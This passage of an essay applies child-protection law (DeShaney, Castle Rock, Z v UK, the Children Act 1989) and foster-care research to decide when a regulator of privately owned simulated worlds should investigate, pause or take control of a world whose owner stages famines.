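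If one inhabitant would suffer a harm nine times as bad as a wrongful entry, the threshold is 1 in 10. With 400 such victims and the same harm from a wrongful entry, *H* is 3,600 times *C*, and the threshold drops to 1 in 3,601, or about 0.03 per cent.

That result would justify a great deal of intervention. Even when cruel worlds are rare, the overseer should act against all 5,085 flagged worlds, though 4,995 of them are decent. If 1 world in 20 is cruel, the overseer should also act against the unflagged worlds, because about 0.55 per cent of those are cruel. For a world with a million inhabitants, a one-in-nine-million chance that it is cruel would be enough. Almost any rumour could meet that threshold, including one started by a rival who wanted the owner's machine.

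Child-protection law does not lower its thresholds like this for large families. If it did, and a wrongful removal cost the same whatever the family's size, the threshold would be 10 per cent for a couple with one child and 1.4 per cent for a couple with eight. The most important reason not to do this is that wrongly removing eight children harms all eight, so the cost is higher. If the whole cost falls on the children, *C* grows as fast as *H*, and the threshold stays at 10 per cent however many there are.

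Courts also try to establish what happened to each child. Section 31 refers to "the child concerned", so a judge has to reach a finding for each sibling, although what a parent did to one may be evidence about the danger to another. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) describes a ruling that year in which Lady Hale said that neither the seriousness of an allegation nor that of its consequences changes the standard of proof. The number of children has no bearing on whether a father hit one of them. A lower standard for large families would also most affect communities that have them, such as the Amish. Because most families are small, courts lose little by ignoring family size.

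The last of these reasons doesn't carry over to worlds, which could have one inhabitant or a billion. An overseer that ignored the difference might use all its resources on worlds with a handful of people. The number of inhabitants should affect which report it investigates first. Whether it should also lower the threshold depends on who would be harmed by a mistake.

Reading a world's crop figures barely harms the inhabitants, and it burdens the owner about as much whether there are 4 of them or 400. The calculation with a fixed *C* describes that step fairly well, so a large population justifies looking on quite weak evidence. But taking over the world could harm all 400 inhabitants, because a clumsy new operator could flood the fields or lose the program's data. If, in a world with one inhabitant, half the harm of a wrongful takeover falls on the owner and half on the inhabitant, only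 the inhabitant's half grows with the population. The threshold for 400 people is then about 5 per cent, which is lower than 10 per cent but far above 0.03 per cent.

Pausing is a step between looking in and taking over. A child's life can't be paused while a court hears evidence, so judges in child-protection cases must choose between leaving the child in possible danger and separating a family on thin evidence. An overseer can stop a simulation and later restart it from the same moment without the inhabitants noticing. The main harm is to the owner, who loses the use of his world for a while. A large population therefore supports a low threshold for pausing too, provided that somebody has to restart the program by a fixed date, since a pause that never ended would be the same for the inhabitants as being switched off.

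Even a minor step like an inspection needs some safeguard against officials who pick on owners they dislike. Inspectors should examine a simulated world only because of something specific about it or because it was chosen in a random selection they cannot influence. A world's size alone should not be grounds for suspecting its owner.

For permanent measures, the overseer should use a fixed standard of proof, as English courts do. The formula could still guide predictions, much as English law lets the gravity of the harm affect what counts as likely. With 400 people in danger, the overseer would then have to show a smaller chance of future famine, but only after proving what the owner had already done.

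### The technician's report

The technician's report is stronger evidence than an automatic flag. Suppose again that 1 world in 1,000 is cruel, and that an employee would come forward in 3 in 10 cruel worlds but would invent such a story in only 1 in 1,000 decent ones. The probability that his report is true is then about 23 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but his possible grudge matters less than it first seems, because many people resent a former employer and very few of them make up a detailed account of staged famines that anyone with access to the records could disprove.

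His report easily meets the section 47 threshold for enquiries, because he has first-hand knowledge and starvation would be significant harm if he is right. An American agency that covered simulated worlds would also accept the report, as long as he could say where the machine was. The overseer should ask him for dates and compare them with the harvest records.

The overseer has to act quickly, because the owner could delete the harvest and weather records in seconds. English judges sometimes let a claimant's lawyers search a business without warning when there is a serious danger that it will destroy evidence, but they demand a very strong case first. An order that only froze the records should require a less strong case, because it would take nothing away from the owner. The hosting firm, if there is one, could carry it out before he heard about it. Only those records should be copied,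 because a copy of the whole world would contain 400 more people.

An owner who refuses to hand over the records may be protecting a trade secret, so his refusal does not prove that there were famines. Under section 44, unreasonable refusal can justify an emergency order when officials have reasonable cause to believe that they need access urgently. The owner's history of famines would make access urgent if the technician's dates were recent. In America, a judge would probably issue a warrant on the technician's sworn account.

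If a simulated world runs much faster than ours, a famine there could be over before an enquiry began. According to the Children's Bureau, the typical American state took about 69 hours on average to make contact after receiving a report in fiscal 2023. The overseer should therefore pause a fast world as soon as it accepts a report. Officials protect nobody if they record their suspicions and do nothing about them, as happened with a Wisconsin caseworker's notes on a boy named Joshua DeShaney.

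Suppose the frozen records show that the granaries are nearly empty and that someone has switched off the rain. The overseer then has reasonable cause to believe that people will soon starve, which is enough for emergency action. Under section 44A of the *Children Act 1989*, a court can order a dangerous adult out of the home and leave the child there, if someone else in the household is willing and able to provide care. The overseer could likewise lock the owner out of the weather controls, have an engineer restore the usual rainfall, and leave the inhabitants where they are to go on looking after each other.

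Permanently excluding the owner would require stronger evidence. If the owner denied everything convincingly, the technician's word alone might not meet the balance-of-probabilities standard, but records of commands sent from the owner's account just before each famine the technician described almost certainly would.

The records might show famines without showing whether the owner ordered them or the maker did, perhaps using a password kept after the sale. In an earlier case that the UK Supreme Court discussed in 2013, judges could not tell whether the mother, the father or the childminder had shaken a baby. The House of Lords held that the section 31 test was still met for the baby, because the harm came from inadequate care, whoever had given it. But the Court of Appeal had ruled that the test was not met for the childminder's own child. By the same reasoning, an overseer could protect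 the 400 without knowing whether the owner or the maker was to blame. If the owner also ran a second world where nothing had gone wrong, the overseer could not take that world away merely because he might have caused the famines in the first.

The owner probably should not also get the protection of *Santosky*. The clear and convincing standard protects a parent's bond with a child, and the owner has no such bond with the inhabitants. He would lose something he bought and enjoys using, and the ordinary civil standard is enough to protect that. The inhabitants have more to lose from an irreversible mistake. Before deleting their world, altering their minds or handing them permanently to a new operator, an overseer should have clear and convincing evidence that doing so would leave them better off, even if it has already proved its case against the owner.

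## Whether the overseer must act or merely may

The technician's report would entitle an overseer to investigate the famines. If the overseer then did nothing, the 400 inhabitants would be as hungry as if no overseer existed. American constitutional law and European human-rights law differ on whether officials violate a child's rights if they know the child is in danger and fail to help.

### Joshua DeShaney

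The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). In 1980, a Wyoming court granted Joshua DeShaney's parents a divorce and gave custody of the baby to his father, Randy, who took him to live in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. In January 1982, Randy's second wife, who was divorcing him, told the police that he had hit the boy and left marks. The county's social services department interviewed Randy, who denied it, and did not pursue the matter.

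A year later Joshua arrived at a hospital with bruises and scrapes. A doctor suspected abuse, and the department obtained an order placing him in the hospital's temporary custody. Three days later a team that included a paediatrician, a psychologist, a detective and the county's lawyer decided they had too little evidence to keep him. They recommended preschool for Joshua and counselling for his father, Randy, and wanted Randy's girlfriend to move out. Randy agreed to cooperate, and the court sent Joshua home.

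Within a month, emergency-room staff reported more suspicious injuries, but the caseworker saw no basis for action. For the next six months she visited monthly. She noticed injuries to Joshua's head and saw that he was not in school and that the girlfriend had not moved out. She recorded all this, along with her suspicion that someone in the home was abusing him. In November 1983 the emergency room reported injuries again. On her next two visits, she was told Joshua was too ill to see her.

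In March 1984 Randy beat Joshua, who was four, into a coma. Surgeons found bleeding in his brain from injuries inflicted over a long period, and his doctors expected him to spend his life in an institution. The caseworker responded, "I just knew the phone would ring some day and Joshua would be dead."

A court convicted Randy of child abuse. Joshua and his mother sued the county, the department and several of its staff for violating his constitutional rights by failing to protect him. They lost by six votes to three.

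### Why the majority found no duty

Chief Justice William Rehnquist read the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause as a limit on what a state may do to people, not as a guarantee of any level of safety. He thought the framers had left that to elected legislatures. He reasoned that because the Constitution does not require a state to protect people from private violence, a state does not violate it by protecting them badly.

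Joshua's lawyers argued that his case was special because the county knew he was in danger and had undertaken to protect him. Rehnquist accepted that states owe care to some people, such as medical treatment to prisoners and reasonable safety to involuntarily committed patients. But he said these duties arise because the state has confined those people and so stopped them from looking after themselves. In his view, officials do not acquire a duty to protect someone by knowing about a danger or by promising to help.

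Joshua was in his father's custody when the beating happened. Rehnquist thought Joshua's three days in hospital made no difference, because sending him home left him no worse off than if the county had never acted. Wisconsin could still make its officials liable under its own tort law.

Rehnquist also had some sympathy for the officials. If they had taken Joshua away too soon, his father would probably have sued them under the same clause for intruding on the family. This is true but awkward for the majority, because if parents can bring a constitutional claim over a premature removal and children cannot bring one over a late removal, a caseworker who fears lawsuits has a reason to wait. An overseer would have even more reason to wait, since the owner can hire a lawyer and the 400 don't know that courts exist.

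### Brennan and Blackmun

Justice William Brennan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, was willing to accept that the Constitution creates no general right to government services. But he thought the majority should have started with what Wisconsin had done rather than what it had failed to do.

Brennan looked again at the leading case on committed patients, which concerned Nicholas Romeo. Romeo had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old child, so the hospital had not made him helpless. In Brennan's view, confinement mattered because it separated Romeo from other people who might have helped him, and the state then had to take their place. Brennan concluded that if a state cuts off private help and then refuses to help, it is responsible for the harm that follows.

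Wisconsin had done something like this to Joshua. Its law directed reports of child abuse to the local social services department. Neighbours who saw or heard the beatings told the police, and both the police and the hospital told the department. Everyone who reported would probably have felt that they had done their part. If the department ignored the reports, nobody else would step in, so the programme could leave a child worse off than if it did not exist.

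Brennan's rule would not have made caseworkers liable for negligence, or for any decision that came from real professional judgement, even a decision to do nothing. He wanted Joshua to have the chance to show that nobody had exercised any judgement.

Justice Harry Blackmun joined Brennan's dissent and also wrote his own, best known for the words "Poor Joshua!" He considered the majority's line between action and inaction an empty formality, and compared his colleagues to judges before the Civil War who denied relief to fugitive slaves on the grounds that the law left them no choice. He argued that the precedents allowed more than one reading and that the Court should have chosen the one that fitted justice and compassion.

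Blackmun was right that the earlier cases did not settle the matter, but a court cannot determine from compassion how much protection a state owes, or to whom. Brennan's principle does give a limit, though its factual basis is weak because nobody showed that a neighbour would have rescued Joshua if the department had not existed. Rehnquist's comparison is still incomplete, because he asked whether Joshua was worse off than if the county had done nothing and ignored the effect of telling everyone else to leave his protection to the county.

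### Custody and danger the state creates

Later American cases mostly concern two exceptions. The first covers people in state custody. Rehnquist noted that a foster child might be enough like a prisoner for the state to owe protection, and several appeals courts had already held that the state does owe foster children protection. This duty can cost the state money. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding that Texas had violated foster children's rights, partly by giving caseworkers far too many children to look after.

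The other exception grew out of Rehnquist's remark that Wisconsin had played no part in creating the danger to Joshua and had not made him more vulnerable to it. Many courts infer that a state must protect people from dangers it creates. The Eighth Circuit's *Sonia Melendez v. City of Grand Island* (2026) restates this rule, under which officials are liable only if their conduct shocks the conscience.

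A Seventh Circuit case illustrates the exception. According to the MacArthur Justice Center's *Johnson Brief in Opposition* (2025), a police officer repeatedly told Amylyn Slaymaker that her husband, who had assaulted her and threatened to kill her, would be in custody for 24 hours, though the officer knew this was false. She went home, and her husband killed her. The officer's side asked the Supreme Court to rule that the Constitution does not recognise this kind of liability. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Estate of Te’Juan Johnson v. Rakes*, 2025), which left the exception in place without endorsing it.

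Two appeals courts have since made such claims harder to bring. In the Fifth Circuit's *Sterling v. City of Jackson* (2026), residents of Jackson, Mississippi, alleged that city officials had let lead into the drinking water and told them it was safe. The full court dismissed their constitutional claims in September by ten votes to five, citing *DeShaney* and finding no right to clean water or truthful information deeply rooted in American history. Judge Catharina Haynes complained in dissent that the majority had not mentioned the residents' separate claim about state-created danger, a theory she said ten other circuits accept.

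In November, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim in *REACH Community Development v. USDHS* (2026) by tenants in Portland, Oregon, who were exposed to tear gas that federal officers used on demonstrators across the street. The court held that people challenging officials' conduct must show both that it shocks the conscience and that it violates a historically rooted right. The case was about harm officers caused directly. If courts apply the same test to failures to protect, though, simulated inhabitants will have no hope of meeting it, because even a judge who accepted the 400 as persons would find no American tradition of protecting anyone like them.

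### A restraining order in Castle Rock

In *DeShaney* the US Supreme Court declined to consider whether Wisconsin's child-protection statutes had entitled Joshua to help, because his lawyers raised the point too late. The Court considered a similar argument in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. Colorado law provided that police "shall arrest" anyone they had probable cause to believe had violated such an order, or seek a warrant if an arrest was impractical.

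According to her complaint, which the Court had to assume was true, her husband took their three daughters, aged ten, nine and seven, one evening in June 1999. She called the police at about half past seven. Two officers came, read the order, said they could do nothing and suggested she call again if the girls were not back by ten. An hour later her husband told her by phone that they were at an amusement park in Denver, but the police would not look for him there. After ten they told her to wait until midnight. At ten to one she went to the station, where an officer took her report and then went to dinner. At twenty past three her husband drove up to the station and opened fire. The police killed him and found the girls' bodies in his truck.

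She lost seven to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police have always had discretion, even under laws that appear to require arrests, and that Colorado would have needed much clearer language to remove it. He added that even a truly mandatory law might serve the public in general without giving any individual a right to have it enforced.

Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that many states had passed laws like Colorado's because police were treating domestic violence as a private matter and ignoring it. This is the better explanation of why Colorado wrote "shall". The order also named the people it protected. Stevens pointed out that Oregon's highest court had allowed people in Gonzales's position to sue under a similar state law, so legislatures can create an enforceable duty.

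A statute providing only that the overseer of a simulated world "shall protect" its inhabitants might leave the overseer as free to do nothing as one that used "may". The statute would need to specify what the overseer must do, for whom, and who can go to court if it doesn't. In the example world, the independent representative whom the 400 would need anyway should have that right.

### Four siblings in England

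The European rule developed from a case as bad as Joshua's, *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), in which the European Court of Human Rights called the four children Z, A, B and C. A health visitor first referred the family to social services in October 1987, when Z, the eldest, was about five and was reportedly stealing food at night. Over the next few years, neighbours said the parents locked the children outside for most of the day, police found the children's bedrooms filthy, and the children's head teacher reported that Z and A were eating from the school's bins.

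Professionals met repeatedly. In January 1991 they heard that the boys slept in wet, soiled bedding in a room with no light, and that B was ravenously hungry. They concluded that the parents were doing what they could and that there was little evidence to support going to court. When the three eldest spent nine days with foster carers that August, B could not understand that he could play in the garden and come back in, because he expected the door to be locked. The children finally left home in 1992 at their mother's demand, after she said she would batter them if they stayed. A child psychiatrist called it the worst neglect and emotional abuse she had seen in her career.

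The children first sued in England for negligence, and lost in the House of Lords in 1995. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's reasons were more practical than Rehnquist's. He reasoned that child protection involves police, doctors and schools as well as the council, so it would be unfair to make only the council pay and very hard to divide the blame. He also feared that councils would protect themselves by delaying urgent removals to gather more facts, and that the extra investigations would take time from other children.

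The European Court looked instead to Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It held that states must protect people from such treatment by private individuals as well as by officials. For children and other vulnerable people, that means taking reasonable steps to stop abuse that officials knew or ought to have known about. The council had known for four and a half years and had the power to remove the children, so the United Kingdom had violated Article 3. Because the British government did not dispute this, the case establishes the rule clearly but gives little help in deciding cases where a violation is less obvious.

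The words "ought to have" mattered more the following year in *E and Others v The United Kingdom*. A man who had pleaded guilty to indecent assault was on probation, on condition that he did not live with his stepchildren. According to CASCAIDr's *E & Ors v United Kingdom* (2017), council staff had reason to believe that he was breaking the condition, but they did nothing. The court found another violation because social services should have realised what was happening, and because their failure to investigate and share information had influenced the course of events. It is much easier to prove that such a failure influenced events than that acting would certainly have stopped the abuse.

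Both courts would condemn what happened to Joshua, and Rehnquist called the facts "undeniably tragic". They differ on whether a government can wrong someone by leaving them to a private abuser. It seems that it can when it has taken on the job of protecting children and has the evidence in its own files. Rehnquist's stronger argument is about who should decide how far that job extends, and a legislature that sets up an overseer can settle that in advance.

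### Both rules in the example world

Neither rule protects simulated inhabitants today, but a legislature could borrow either. Suppose the overseer receives the technician's report and ignores it, and the owner orders another famine. Under *DeShaney* the overseer has violated no constitutional duty, because the 400 were in the owner's custody and the overseer only knew about them. Under *Z and Others* it has failed them, because it had a detailed report of severe suffering and could reasonably have started by reading the harvest records.

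Rehnquist's rule and the European rule would both require the overseer to care for the inhabitants once it takes control of the machine. The inhabitants would then depend on the overseer more completely than any prisoner has depended on a jailer, so even Rehnquist would require it to keep them fed. But his rule gives an overseer that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason never to take control, since its duty would begin when it stepped in to help. The European rule weakens that incentive, because ignoring a known famine would violate the inhabitants' rights even if the overseer had never taken control.

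An overseer that pauses the world, finds the records inconclusive and hands everything back may leave the inhabitants in more danger, because the owner now knows that someone has informed on him and may punish them or hide the next famine better. Rehnquist would say, as he did of Joshua's three days in hospital, that they are no worse off than before. But if the visit made punishment or concealment more likely, the overseer has increased their danger and should at least keep watching. The same applies if the overseer falsely assures the technician that the 400 are safe, so that he stops looking for anyone else to help them.

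### When the state keeps rescuers out

*DeShaney* depended on the state's having played no part in the danger. Even if a government did not order the famines, the owner can carry them out undisturbed partly because it enforces his rights. A stranger who broke into the building to switch on the rain would be trespassing. If the technician did it from home with an old password, he would probably be committing a computer crime, and if he published the records, the owner could sue him for breach of confidence. The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people have starved within reach of food because the law gave it to someone else. In the example world, the law protects the owner's control over whether there is a harvest at all.

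This argument could make the state responsible for too much. The law gave Randy DeShaney custody of his son, Joshua, and a neighbour who took the boy away might have faced a kidnapping charge. But trespass law also gives some protection to anyone who is cruel behind a locked door. Brennan cited *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce private agreements to keep Black families out of a neighbourhood. Judges have rarely extended that decision, because if enforcing a private right always made the state responsible for how people used it, hardly any conduct would count as private.

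But property law usually makes an exception for emergencies. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee untied it. Vermont's highest court held that the family could sue, because necessity had entitled them to use the dock. Likewise, a neighbour who pushed open the DeShaneys' door to stop Joshua being beaten would have had a good defence. The technician might have none, because if a state's courts cannot recognise an inhabitant as a person, as in Utah, a judge may see only a former employee tampering with someone else's computer. The law might then allow nobody to step in to save the 400.

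The state's role is even clearer when it acts against a particular rescuer. Suppose the technician has secretly restored the rain twice. The owner finds out and asks a judge to make the technician surrender the password. If the judge agrees, the next famine will harm people the technician would have fed. The state will have left them worse off than if it had done nothing, which is the comparison Rehnquist used.

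A government is not responsible for every famine an owner stages merely because it enforces property rights. But if it knows about a famine and continues to keep rescuers out, it plays a part in it. Letting anyone in would be reckless, since an amateur might corrupt the program and a thief could claim to be a rescuer. The government therefore has good reason to let only a competent overseer intervene. If it does so, it should require the overseer to act, for the reason Brennan gave.

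He also cited *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971), which held that a state could not refuse divorces to people too poor to pay court fees, because only its courts could grant one. A legislature that lets the owner defend his machine in court but forbids courts to hear anyone on behalf of the 400 has likewise blocked their only legal remedy.

### A duty without inspectors

Even a sincere legislature might create a duty without funding it. Suppose the overseer has 20 inspectors for 100,000 simulated worlds, and each inspector can check 50 worlds a year. Together they can check 1,000 worlds a year, so each world would be inspected once a century on average. The overseer could not then fulfil a duty to protect every inhabitant.

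Courts have noticed this problem. Scalia quoted a Washington State court's warning that making police search for an absent offender would create a "completely open-ended" duty, with no limit on how long or how hard they had to look. The European test requires only reasonable steps, and in an earlier case on police protection, *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Under England's *Children Act 1989*, a council that decides a child needs protection must act so far as is reasonably practicable.

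These limits are fair to officials, but they let a government reduce the overseer's duty by cutting its budget. An overseer with no inspectors would learn about very few famines and could plausibly claim that it couldn't have known about the rest. To prevent this, the legislature should set a minimum share of worlds that the overseer must inspect each year and fund the inspections by charging every owner a licence fee, so that the number of inspectors grows with the number of worlds.

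The overseer's other duties should be specific enough for a court to check. It might be required to read each report within a day, preserve a world's records when the allegation would be serious if true, and give written reasons whenever it decides to do nothing. Brennan's standard would suit the remaining decisions, where the overseer would have to choose between a warning, a pause and a change of control.

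Damages would be a poor way to enforce the overseer's duties. They would probably come out of the inspection budget, much as Browne-Wilkinson feared that damages would use up money needed for other children. The 400 inhabitants also have no way to spend the money, so an order to act would help them more. Under section 84 of the *Children Act 1989*, a government minister can declare that a council has failed in its duties and direct it to carry them out, and a court can enforce the direction. The inhabitants' representative should be able to ask a judge for a similar order directly, because a minister who had cut the overseer's budget might not want to issue one.

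Lack of money would rarely excuse ignoring a report like the technician's, because one inspector could check his dates in an afternoon.

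## Whether intervention leaves the protected better off

An overseer that confirmed the technician's dates would have good grounds to intervene, and the European rule would require it to. Intervening could still leave the 400 inhabitants worse off. Child-protection agencies take the same risk whenever they remove a child from home, and economists have found a way to measure how removal affects children.

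### Why simple comparisons mislead

Nearly 20 per cent of American prisoners under 30 spent part of their childhood in foster care, as Doyle noted in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007). But agencies tend to remove the children in the worst danger, many of whom might have gone to prison anyway, so the figure doesn't show that foster care leads to prison. Conversely, if agencies are good at picking the children who will gain most from removal, the average result makes removal look better than it would be for a child they were unsure about.

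Deciding removals at random would avoid both biases, but no agency could do that with a child it believed was in danger. Doyle found a substitute in Illinois, where local offices spread the work evenly by giving each new case to the next investigator on a rota. Some investigators were much more willing than others to recommend removal, so a family's chance of losing a child depended partly on whose turn it was. Doyle checked that strict and lenient investigators had received similar cases. If they had, any later difference between the two groups of children should come from the strict investigators' extra removals.

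Doyle (2008), in *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, applied the method to 23,254 children from outside the Chicago area. Moving from a lenient investigator (at the 10th percentile of strictness) to a strict one (at the 90th) raised the share of children who entered foster care from 14 to 21 per cent. It also raised the share whom police later arrested as adults from 25 to 28 per cent. So for every 100 children, strict investigators sent 7 more into care, and police arrested 3 more. If the investigators made no other difference to the children, the 3 extra arrests must come from those 7, and removal raised the chance of arrest by:

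(28 − 25) ÷ (21 − 14) ≈ 0.43

That is 43 percentage points. Doyle's full calculations gave 39 points by one method and 22 by another.

The method assumes that investigators affect children only through removal. That is plausible in Illinois, where other staff took over once a child entered care, though a tactless investigator might upset a family that kept its children. The method also assumes that a strict investigator would remove every child whom a lenient one would. Even if both assumptions hold, the result applies only to marginal children, those about whom investigators would disagree, and not to children whom all of them would remove.

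### Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island

Doyle's 2007 study followed children on public health insurance whose families Illinois first investigated between 1990 and 2001, mostly when the children were between 5 and 15. Among 15,039 children in the Chicago area, removal raised the chance of ending up in juvenile court by about 35 percentage points for children whose cases were borderline. Among 20,091 girls across the state, it raised the chance of a teenage birth by about 29 percentage points in borderline cases. He concluded that children in such cases, especially older ones, tended to do better at home.

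He also urged caution because the estimates were very large and very imprecise. The increase in juvenile court cases could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 62 points, and the evidence on teenage births was weaker still. His data are better for ruling out a large benefit from removal than for measuring the harm it did.

Michigan's results were almost the reverse. Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used the same method on 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. About a quarter of the marginal children who stayed at home were the subject of a new allegation in a later school year, and removal roughly halved that figure. Removed children also attended about ten more days of school a year, and their maths scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly from the 33rd to the 46th percentile. The maths result is only weakly significant,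 but the data rule out harm on anything like the scale Doyle found. Baron and Gross (2022) found in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* that placement also substantially reduced arrests and convictions in adulthood.

In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues (2021) studied Rhode Island children whose homes the state had investigated before they turned six. They estimated that removal raised the 2,614 girls' later test scores by 1.37 standard deviations and cut their chance of repeating a school year by 43 percentage points. A test-score gain that large would lift an average pupil above nine-tenths of her classmates, so the exact figure is hard to believe, though the direction may well be right. They detected no effect for the 3,142 boys, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

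Gross and Baron object that the Rhode Island data cover only confirmed allegations. The same investigator decides whether to confirm an allegation and whether to remove the child, so a strict investigator's confirmed cases may differ from a lenient one's. When Gross and Baron left unconfirmed cases out of their own data, the benefits of removal looked much smaller. The Rhode Island team checked a limited set of unconfirmed cases and found no sign of this bias.

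Removal can also increase child deaths. Helénsdotter's *Surviving Childhood* (2023) uses 26,481 observations transcribed from Swedish court documents to compare judges who favoured removal with judges who did not. She found that court-ordered removal greatly increased deaths among children whose cases could have gone either way, an effect that a study measuring only test scores would miss. The increase came mainly from suicides while the children were still in care.

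### Why the results differ

Foster care in 1990s Illinois was unusually bad. Children stayed in care longer there than in any other state, typically about four years in Doyle's samples, compared with 19 months in Gross and Baron's later Michigan sample. In 1998, 45 per cent of Illinois foster children had lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 per cent in Michigan during the later study. Gross and Baron think these differences, along with national reforms that shortened stays and placed more children with relatives, are the likeliest explanation for the studies' different results.

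*Economics of Foster Care* (Bald, Doyle and colleagues, 2022) points to evidence that Illinois's poor results did not come simply from removing too many children who were in little danger. Lenient investigators hesitate only over fairly serious cases, yet in Illinois the effect of removal on teenage births was worse for children whose removal was a close call for a lenient investigator. In Rhode Island, however, the girls who seemed to be in the most danger gained the most from removal. So the seriousness of the abuse does not settle whether foster care will help. The answer can also depend on which outcome one counts. The same review describes research from South Carolina in which removal made children less likely to repeat a school year but roughly doubled juvenile delinquency.

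Age probably matters too. The gains in Michigan were clearest for children aged ten or under, though Doyle's adult arrest results were similar for younger and older children.

Michigan's removed children did no better than the others in the first year, while most were still in care. The gains came later, after 85 per cent of the marginal children had gone back to their parents. Gross and Baron infer that the parents had improved. To get their children back, parents had to satisfy a judge that the home was safe, and the state paid for help such as drug treatment and parenting classes. Parents whose children had been removed were less likely to mistreat any child years later. Families who received services without removal showed little improvement, so the prospect of regaining a child may have led parents to use the help.

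This is encouraging for some world-owners. One who let a drought continue because he didn't understand his software could lose the controls for six months, learn to run the world properly and then get them back. But the owner of the example world causes famine knowingly, because he enjoys it. Training would not change that, so an overseer would need some other reason to trust him again.

### The Bucharest trial

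The foster-care studies mix the effects of what a child leaves with the effects of where the child goes. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial in Romania, concentrated on where the child goes. In April 2001 researchers recruited 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months from all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children, excluding those with conditions such as foetal alcohol syndrome. They drew names from a hat to place half the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the other half stayed in the institutions. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution.

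At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay in the institutions and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster group were also less irritable as teenagers. The review *Early stress exposure* adds that early removal may have been especially important.

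The researchers did not stop children from moving later, and some of those assigned to institutions went on to live with families. The difference between the groups therefore probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and in an institution. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, found some risk of bias in each of six reports from the trial. Because the children were assigned at random, the trial is still better evidence than a comparison in which officials had chosen which children to move.

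The state set up the Bucharest institutions to care for children without adequate parents. An overseer that seized cruel worlds and ran them all in one building, with two engineers for fifty worlds, could easily repeat that mistake. The researchers in Bucharest found and trained foster families first. An overseer should likewise have a competent operator ready before it seizes a world, and should check on that operator as it would check on an owner.

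### Who gets removed

A system that helps on average can still help the wrong people. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200,000 maltreatment allegations and found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment if left at home. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of this gap, and investigators for the rest.

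An earlier paper, *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023), seems to contradict this. It traced the large number of Black children in care mostly to higher rates of investigation, and found that investigators then removed Black and white children at similar rates. The two findings can both be true if the white children under investigation were in more danger on average, because equal removal rates would then mean that investigators were treating equally endangered children differently.

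The gap in removal rates between Black and white children is concentrated among children who really were at risk, so Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may be leaving some white children in dangerous homes. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agencies remove too many Black children. Where removal helps, as it seems to in Michigan, the disparity harms the white children left in dangerous homes.

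An overseer's inspectors could fail to intervene when they should, or intervene when they shouldn't. If a world's inhabitants looked like crabs rather than humans, inspectors might be slow to recognise their hunger and leave them to starve, or might find their world so strange that they seized it without good reason. Assigning inspectors by rota would help the overseer detect such mistakes, because it could then compare what different inspectors did with similar worlds and how the inhabitants fared afterwards.

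The overseer of a simulated world could run an even cleaner experiment by copying the world and intervening in only one version. But that would create a second population just to let it suffer, so the overseer should accept weaker evidence.

### Remedies for the example world

Any competent investigator who saw the example world's harvest records would want to stop the famines, and the foster-care studies do not measure outcomes in cases where investigators agree. The studies are more useful for a borderline world, such as one with hard winters and a careless owner, and for choosing a remedy once the overseer has decided to act.

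Foster care protects children from danger at home by removing them, which also separates them from their parents and often from their school and friends. An overseer of a simulation can often end the danger without removing the inhabitants from their home.

| Remedy | Effect on the inhabitants' lives and ties | Can it be undone? | Closest child-protection measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop the famines | They eat again; homes, families and memories stay as they are | Yes, a court can change or lift it | A court order that sets conditions while the child stays at home |
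| Monitoring | Almost none if inspectors read only harvests and deaths; a loss of privacy if they read more | Inspectors can stop, but cannot unread a letter | A caseworker's regular visits |
| New operator | Same neighbours and same country, under a different controller | Usually, unless the operator has changed something permanent | Putting a dangerous adult out of the home and finding another carer |
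| Pausing | They experience nothing and resume where they stopped | Yes, if the data survive and somebody restarts the program | A short emergency order, though no child's life stops during one |
| Transfer elsewhere | Little if the whole world moves together; a great deal if they go to separate worlds | Partly; people can return, but not to the years they missed | Foster care, or adoption if it is permanent |
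| Deletion | Every life and every relationship ends | No | None |

An order to stop the famines disturbs the inhabitants least, but it works only if the owner obeys. Because he has hidden his actions before, the overseer would also have to monitor compliance. Even then, it might learn of a new famine only after the grain had run out. A technical lock on the rainfall would be safer than relying on the owner's promise.

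Appointing a new operator removes that danger and keeps the inhabitants together, but it gives control to a stranger whose mistakes could affect all 400 at once. The Illinois results are a reason not to change operators repeatedly. A foster child who changes homes has to learn a new household's rules. Inhabitants whose operators kept changing might face a new climate every few years, and they couldn't plan a harvest if operators disagreed about whether the rivers should flood in spring.

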